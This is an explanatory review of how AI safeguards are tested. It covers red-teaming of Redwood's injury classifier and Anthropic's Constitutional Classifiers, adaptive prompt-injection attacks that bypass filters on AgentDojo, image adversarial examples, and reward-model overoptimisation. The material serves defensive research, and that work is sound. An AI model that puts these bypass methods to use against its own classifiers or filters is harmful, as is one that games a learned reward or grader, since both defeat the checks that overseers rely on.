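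One researcher also rated the severity of the injuries in ten successful attacks on each classifier, from 1 (no injury) to 10 (maximum severity), without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled. Attacks on the more heavily trained classifiers were somewhat milder. The worst against the first classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst against the last only implied that someone's father had died. This suggests that the time per attack understates the improvement, although the evidence is one person's rating of 40 snippets.

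There is also some evidence that training fixed old weaknesses without introducing many new ones. The last classifier caught most of the snippets written to fool its predecessors, and most of the snippets that fooled it also fooled the earlier classifiers.

A longer attack time does not guarantee safety. At 26 minutes per failure, a contractor would still find about 18 in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 for the first classifier, and an attacker may need only one. Several attackers can work at once, and anyone can reuse a successful input. The test also let attackers write the continuation as well as the prompt, so some of their successes may be sentences that the story generator would almost never produce. The attack time is therefore a poor estimate of risk in ordinary use, but it is more relevant to a filter whose users control the text.

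### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood soon became less positive about the project. In September 2022, the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* under his username (dmz, 2022). He regrets the tone of Redwood's original blog post and says it gave a misleading impression of how much the project had achieved. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation, but they still found failures by random sampling, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate of those failures.

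The post weakens the case for calling the filter robust, though it does not retract the measured doubling in attack time. After the paper appeared, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

In a second, perhaps more damaging check, the researchers raised the threshold from about 0.2% to 50%, the level at which a classifier simply picks the more likely label. The classifier then called more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets in the validation set harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. So it had not really learned to recognise these injuries, and any protection it gave came from the very low threshold.

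dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from recognising the style of the attacks. Contractors reused simple tactics, and the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted examples. A classifier could learn to distrust text with those telltale signs and still miss an injury described in ordinary prose. Since the final evaluation used the same tool and the same kind of attack as the last training round, it could not rule this out.

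The contractors' instructions may explain why the attacks were mild. Redwood had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the continuation injurious, which rewarded borderline cases. dmz suggests paying for blatant failures instead and retraining after many small batches. He does not think the project proves that adversarial training fails, because better execution might have changed the result.

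### Paying outsiders to attack a safety classifier

Anthropic has since run attack tests on a much larger scale. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. LLMs write the classifiers' training examples, guided by a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most questions in a domain.

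*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first paid programme, which tested a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug-hunting programmes, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

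None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. The all-or-nothing goal disappointed the software developer Simon Willison (2025), since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. The prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

An LLM decided whether each answer was detailed enough, so the test of one learned grader depended on another. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited this scoring system, and that many answers were much less useful than their high scores suggested. The number of successful attacks can therefore overstate how weak the classifiers are.

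Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports on a public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, so a test that stopped then would have reported no successes. Four people succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had one unrealistic advantage, an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough.

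*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, comparing four successive systems. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it worked on at least six of eight questions, again with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The intervals in the table treat the number of jailbreaks found as a Poisson count and are not from the paper.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight |
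|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 1 |
| Cheap first stage, stronger second stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so it achieved this robustness with a far lower false positive rate than Redwood's.

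The order of the four systems is less certain than their point estimates suggest. Even if the first and last were equally robust, there would be a 15% chance that one or none of their 14 combined high-risk jailbreaks would be against the last, because it faced fewer attempts. That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but successive attempts by the same person are not. Unlike Redwood, Cunningham and colleagues did not assign attackers at random. The rewards, four of the eight questions and some of the guarded models also changed between programmes.

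Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours also doesn't rule out a rate of about one success every 580 hours, by the rule of three, even if all the hours are independent and the attackers equally skilled. The result can depend heavily on the choice of attackers. For the third system, nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

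Attackers and developers can also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale and notes that the field has no agreed one. Redwood had the same difficulty when it needed to compare the severity of different examples, such as one with an exploding heart and one with a hint about a dead father.

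Any result also applies only to the classifier that people attacked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes training a new safety classifier after someone reported a way to bypass the old one. Hours spent attacking the old classifier are only indirect evidence about the new one, which may have different weaknesses. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* therefore keeps paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems.

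## Image classifiers and prompt-injection filters: fixed attack sets against adaptive attackers

A program, rather than hired people, can search for images that fool an image classifier. Researchers have run these searches for more than a decade, and have repeatedly concluded that a classifier was robust when the search had only failed to find the images that fool it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err. For images, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. An attacker can often reduce a classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, even when the classifier beats people on ordinary images (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

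Ordinary test accuracy counts an image as correct if the classifier f gets that one image right. Robust accuracy is stricter. It is the share of test images x, with correct class y, for which

f(x + δ) = y for every alteration δ that changes no colour value by more than ε.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the limit ε on how far an attacker may change each colour value is usually 8/255, or about 3% of the value's range. A random sample of photographs contains almost no images altered in the precise way that fools a classifier. A classifier could therefore score 95% on the unaltered test images and still fail on some altered version of every one.

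Nobody can check every permitted alteration of an image, so researchers run an attack that searches for one the classifier gets wrong. A typical attack computes the gradient, meaning how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. It then changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the error most, and repeats. If the attack finds no mistake, the image counts as robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weaker attack misses more mistakes, so it makes the classifier's measured accuracy higher.

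### Published defences that failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers who knew everything about the classifier. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a step with no gradient or by randomising the input. These classifiers still misclassified images close to the test images, but the standard attack, which follows the gradient, could no longer find them. New attacks that worked around the missing gradients broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

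Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for those six defences, excluding any adversarial training the papers had added. An ordinary network with no defence scored 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training, the method Redwood later used on its injury filter, did not hide the gradient, and the version in the study kept 47% accuracy under attack.

A classifier's gradient can also vanish by accident. Multiplying all its scores by a large constant changes none of its verdicts, but its confidence in the right class rounds to 1 and its gradient rounds to 0. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. The standard attack barely worked on it until they divided the scores by a constant.

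Researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attackers, who tailor their inputs to the system under test. The share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all 13 of the recent defences they attacked, and found that most added no robustness.

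Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. But they chose the defences before they knew the outcomes, and they reported every case. Their attacks also needed no new techniques. Many of the papers that proposed the defences had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own analysis.

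### Rules for testing against an attacker

Carlini and colleagues had already published rules for such tests in 2019. The developer first states a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For images, this includes the limit ε. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture. The attacker should know how the defence works, although the defender may keep a small, easily replaced secret, like a password.

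The tester then tries to break this particular defence with several kinds of attack. Trying two variants of the same gradient method adds little, but an attack that ignores the gradient can show that the gradient is misleading. An attack that the developer used in training is also a poor test on its own, because the classifier may have learned to resist only that attack. Redwood's final evaluation had this weakness.

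Testers should combine the results of different attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.

Evaluators also need evidence that the search has converged, meaning that more effort would not find more mistakes. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, while a larger perturbation limit ε should, until the attack works on every image. Athalye and colleagues list other signs that something is wrong with the search: one big step works better than many small ones, an attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it, or random noise finds mistakes that the gradient attack missed.

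Finally, the developer reports accuracy on unaltered inputs and the attack success rate at each ε. Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could still pass every item on their list.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

According to Croce and Hein, even papers that tried to follow the rules got wrong results, partly because every attack has settings that someone must tune. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, and one of these uses an error measure that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. A third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters its classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradient.

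Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two models, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack computes new inputs for each model, so it is not a fixed attack set. But its method stays the same, whereas a fully adaptive attacker would also redesign the method. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, deals with this by excluding classifiers that have no gradient, behave randomly or run an optimisation each time they classify an image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) supports caution about models that adjust themselves during use, since attacks designed for static models may not work on them.

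RobustBench also flags a result if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this flag because of one model whose paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%.

Once the measurement was fixed, progress became visible, but it has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and colleagues' paper had a robust accuracy of 66.6%. The best in July 2026 had 75.3%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). That model correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it made about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of the difference comes from the design of the networks. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at this ε, the average gap in accuracy on unaltered images is 12.0 percentage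 points against the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 against ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

The software that runs the attacks needs checking too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and gave each an optimality score, which reaches 100% if the attack does as well as the best attack in the comparison at every size of alteration. One of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from one software library and 26% from another. Small differences in the code, such as the number of restarts, can have this effect. A developer who used the worse library would report a more robust classifier without having changed it. Even an attack that scores 100% could be weaker than one outside the comparison.

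### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an e-mail, that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Some defences are learned graders that filter retrieved text by classifying each piece as clean or as an attack. Developers have often validated these filters on a fixed attack set, which they collect in advance and reuse unchanged on every system.

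*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed test with an adaptive one on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The fixed test used five kinds of ready-made attack on 420 cases, each of which paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the adaptive test, six automated attackers revised their text after seeing how the defended agent behaved. A checker for each task decided whether the attack had worked, so no LLM judge was needed to count successes.

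The table gives attack success rates for an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters. MELON compares the agent's actions with those in a hidden second run, MetaSecAlign trains the model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text, and RETA is He and colleagues' own defence.

| Defence | Fixed attacks, average | Adaptive attackers, average | Most successful adaptive attacker |
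|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The rise in PIGuard's attack success rate from 3.3% to 50% does not compare the same set of cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, all chosen because a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended agent. The most successful fixed attack on PIGuard worked in 24 of the 420 cases. If all 24 were among the chosen 40, that attack would succeed in 60% of them without any adaptation. That much overlap is unlikely, but a smaller overlap could account for some of the rise.

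Comparing each defence with the undefended agent is fairer, because both faced the same attackers on the same 40 cases. PIGuard reduced successful attacks by about 90% in the fixed test, but in the adaptive test slightly more attacks succeeded on average than with no defence. MELON's reduction fell from 88% to 35%, and MetaSecAlign's from 89% to 61%. The fixed test had made these three defences look equally good. The choice of cases can't explain PIGuard's result, since picking cases where the undefended agent had failed should, if anything, make the defences look better.

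With 40 cases, each rate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for PIGuard's 50% runs from 34% to 66%. He et al. repeated the comparison on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and PIGuard again did no better than no defence. The averages were 18.8% with PIGuard and 14.2% with no defence.

The adaptive attackers were also far from the strongest possible. Against an undefended agent, the most successful one succeeded in only 57.5% of the 40 cases, while at least one fixed attack had, by design, succeeded in every case. An attacker who tried the fixed attacks first would have done better. The table also reports each attacker separately, so at least one of the six may have succeeded in a larger share of cases than the last column shows.

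RETA's low attack success rates need independent testing, because He and colleagues designed both the defence and its evaluation. Most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests by their own authors. RETA's 7.5% is also imprecise, because it comes from three successes in 40, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 20%.

A filter can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking useful work. PromptGuard stopped every attempt in two of the five fixed attacks, but the agent then completed fewer than 20% of the users' own tasks, compared with 46% without a defence. This loss is equivalent to the accuracy a defended image classifier can lose on unaltered images.

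Other adaptive tests have produced higher success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had found rates near zero.

### Certified robustness

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work, so some researchers try to prove robustness directly. A certificate for an image is a proof that no alteration within a stated distance changes the classifier's prediction. The share of test images that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

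Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain certificates. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and classifies them all. Its verdict is the most common class. Suppose this class wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but the old and new clouds overlap. The winning class must therefore keep a share of at least

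Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the verdict stays the same, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the certified distance is 0.32, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Reaching 0.5, RobustBench's limit for this kind of distance on CIFAR-10, requires p = 97.7%. The system has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if all of 100,000 copies agree, the certified distance at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ.

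The proof works for any underlying classifier and any attacker who stays within the distance. But it shows only that the verdict is stable, and a stable verdict can still be wrong. It also covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Carlini and colleagues count this as a key limitation, because proofs about a set of test images don't carry over to other images. A system can compute a new certificate for each image it receives, but the developer must use a sample from the ordinary distribution to estimate what share of future images will get one.

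Certificates have also guaranteed less robustness than attacks suggest is possible. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when alterations to the images were large.

Distance is a reasonable stand-in for meaning in images. A picture of a cat still shows a cat if no pixel changes much, so every image within a small distance of it should get the same verdict. Text has no such convenient measure. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning and share hardly a word with the original. A certificate that covers all texts within three changed words would therefore include some texts that should get a different verdict and leave out most rewordings of an attack.

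In He and colleagues' threat model, a prompt injector can write anything in the material the agent retrieves, rather than having to start from an ordinary text. A developer would have to certify the filter on every text that could lead the agent to carry out the attacker's task. Defining that set precisely would require solving the problem that the filter is supposed to solve.

Some developers avoid the problem by restricting the agent instead of classifying the text. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so that material can't redirect the plan. He et al. left these systems out of their comparison, arguing that a fair test would need tasks that require the agent to rely on untrusted material.

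### Attackers with limited resources

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume an attacker who will take as long as necessary. A developer might object that real attackers have limited time, so such tests overstate the practical risk. Carlini and colleagues concede part of this, saying that if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm, it may be unacceptable to give up any accuracy on ordinary inputs.

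But He and colleagues' attackers had limited resources. They had no access to the model's internal workings, and four of the six could make only 80 to 260 attempts per case. Against PIGuard, the better of the two attackers with 80 attempts succeeded in 25% of cases, and the one with 200 attempts succeeded in 50%. A program can easily make that many attempts, so PIGuard's weakness does not depend on assuming an unlimited attacker.

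The attackers had one unrealistic advantage in that they could see everything the agent did and whether the attack had worked, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may never find out if it worked. If the defence is public, however, the attacker can practise on a private copy first. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. The attacks were tested on only two small models, so success rates on the larger models in commercial agents may differ.

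The reply is stronger when failures take a lot of work to find. An attacker with unlimited time and attempts would beat both Redwood's injury filter and Anthropic's production classifiers, so a test that assumed such an attacker would not distinguish a classifier that takes minutes to beat from one that takes hours. Developers can avoid this by reporting the attacker's success rate after different numbers of attempts, such as 10, 100 and 1,000.

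## Reward models: measuring true quality as optimisation increases

A developer can test a reward model in a similar way, by optimising against it in steps and recording both its score and an independent measure of true quality at each step. Overoptimisation begins when true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "overoptimisation" for the whole pattern, in which optimising a proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse".

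For best-of-N, the steps are increasing values of N. For reinforcement learning, the developer can save copies of the policy during training, or train several policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. Measuring true quality is the expensive part, because every point on the curve needs its own labels.

### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on labellers' choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a range of policies against it, using different KL penalties to vary the optimisation pressure. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by the original posters.

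Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with what people liked. They plotted this curve but did not state the KL divergence at which preference began to fall. They illustrated overoptimisation with a policy that had a KL divergence of 250. Its summaries were long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still gave the rough gist of the posts.

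A bias towards longer summaries may explain part of this. When people improved a summary by shortening it, a later version of the reward model scored the new version higher a little under two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the more usual statistic, agreement with individual labellers. Their larger reward model agreed with them on 69.7% of pairs from a policy trained only to imitate human summaries, and on 62.3% of pairs from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the optimised summaries may have been harder to rank, rather than optimisation having made the reward model less accurate. Comparing each policy with the same human-written summaries avoids this problem, because the standard stays fixed as the policy changes.

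### A larger reward model in place of people

Fitting a formula to such a curve takes many precise measurements, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions. They defined true quality as the score this model gave.

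A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reference labelled the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a small reward model and scored the resulting answers with the reference. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and measured true quality in standard deviations of the reference's scores.

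Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method, so a developer has to estimate them from measurements.

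The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

### One curve in numbers

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, and the small reward model's own score rises as 1.2d. These values are illustrative, not Gao and colleagues' estimates. The KL divergences come from the usual best-of-N formula.

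| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The slope of the true-quality curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β = 2. The curve therefore peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, where its height is α²/4β = 1. It is flat near the peak, so a developer who overshoots to 1,000 candidates loses only 5% of the gain. At 60,000 candidates the loss is a third, although the reward model's score is the highest in the table.

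True quality returns to its starting level at d = α/β = 4, or 16 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-N would need about 24 million candidates to reach that point, so with these coefficients it becomes impractical long before it makes answers worse than unselected ones.

Reinforcement learning does not slow down in this way. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Under their reinforcement-learning formula, true quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. It falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If the square law held throughout, a run would reach that point in about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

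### What moved the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β to 0.125 moves the peak from 4 nats to 16 and doubles its height. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes, so a larger reward model helped only by slowing the decline.

More training data also raised true quality and reduced overoptimisation, but its effect on α and β was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

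The researchers found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. The models all learned from the same reference and started from the same family of language models.

The size of the policy mattered less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

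A KL penalty didn't help either, except as a way of stopping early. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher reward-model score at a given KL divergence, but its true quality was no better. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and the two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true quality against the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that people judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good when their average reward model scores were the same.

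Gao and colleagues link their coefficients to the variants of Goodhart's law. In the example, the reward model's score at first rises by 0.2 more per unit of d than true quality does. They would attribute this gap to noise in the score, which is the regressional variant. Gaussian noise alone would never make true quality fall, so they attribute β mostly to the extremal variant, in which the policy writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

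If that is right, fresh labels should help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on the current policy's outputs before each stage. Putting d/k into the reinforcement-learning formula and summing over the k stages gives an extra βd log k of true quality. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

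### The reference model's own mistakes

Such a curve measures agreement with the reference, which is also a learned model. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out the gap between the reference's labels and what people actually want. They also warn that the synthetic results may not transfer, because errors in different reward models can be correlated. If the reference and the small reward model both overrate the same kind of bad answer, the mistake shows up on the curve as an improvement.

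One of their own examples illustrates the problem. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the small reward model picked "A sponge". At N = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, and at N = 30,000 it picked one that described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in. The reference scored the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55, so by this measure the pothole answer was the best in the series.

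Both OpenAI studies used GPT-3 models, which are small and old by current standards, so we can infer little from their coefficients about reward models in use today. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic design with a 70-billion-parameter reference and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true quality that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates.

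That peak rose in line with the square root of log M, so the returns from extra labels diminished quickly. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. This form fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or to the square root of M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, and the data could not distinguish the two. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

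Aouad and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose the true quality of possible answers is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of answers is relevant to any one question. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so a policy that learns from them chooses among about 2pM relevant ones. The best of these is on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can also gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of these limits applies, so moving much beyond log(pM) nats brings no further benefit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

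This argument explains why true quality stops rising, but not why it falls. It also assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers other than those compared, whereas a real reward model generalises to answers outside its training data.

The curve's general shape does not seem to depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data, and measured quality by how often GPT-4, itself a learned judge, preferred the results. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, did about equally well, so the results support the use of d more than they support the logarithm in the formula.

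Tasks with checkable answers avoid that weakness. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used best-of-N on reasoning problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell with N for each of the three reward models they plotted. They studied one of these models in detail and tried to prevent the fall by penalising unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its prediction error on a new answer as the penalty.

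| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

A learned reference cannot have caused these falls. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, picking the policy's most typical answer worked better than using the reward model's score at all. But the experiments used only one policy, with 3 billion parameters, and Gui and colleagues found few such failures in their own pools of answers. The size of the problem therefore varies with the reward model and the task.

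Few studies have used human judges to measure how true quality changes as optimisation increases. Stiennon and colleagues published a test with human preferences, but six years later Aouad and colleagues still list one as future work.

### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model gives a high score by mistake, a second might not make the same mistake. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

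Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The numbers below are invented to show how the methods differ. For the third method, the variance is multiplied by 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-N experiments.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
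| Sound answer | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| Bad answer that four models overrate | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the sound one. The other two methods reject the bad answer that the models disagree on, but no method rejects the one that all five models overrate.

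Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reference model and, in the main experiments, 44-million-parameter reward models. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, taking the lowest score from several reward models, or subtracting the variance of their scores from the mean, removed all visible overoptimisation. Using the mean alone still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Final true quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

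In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed the rest without noticeably lowering true quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered true quality considerably.

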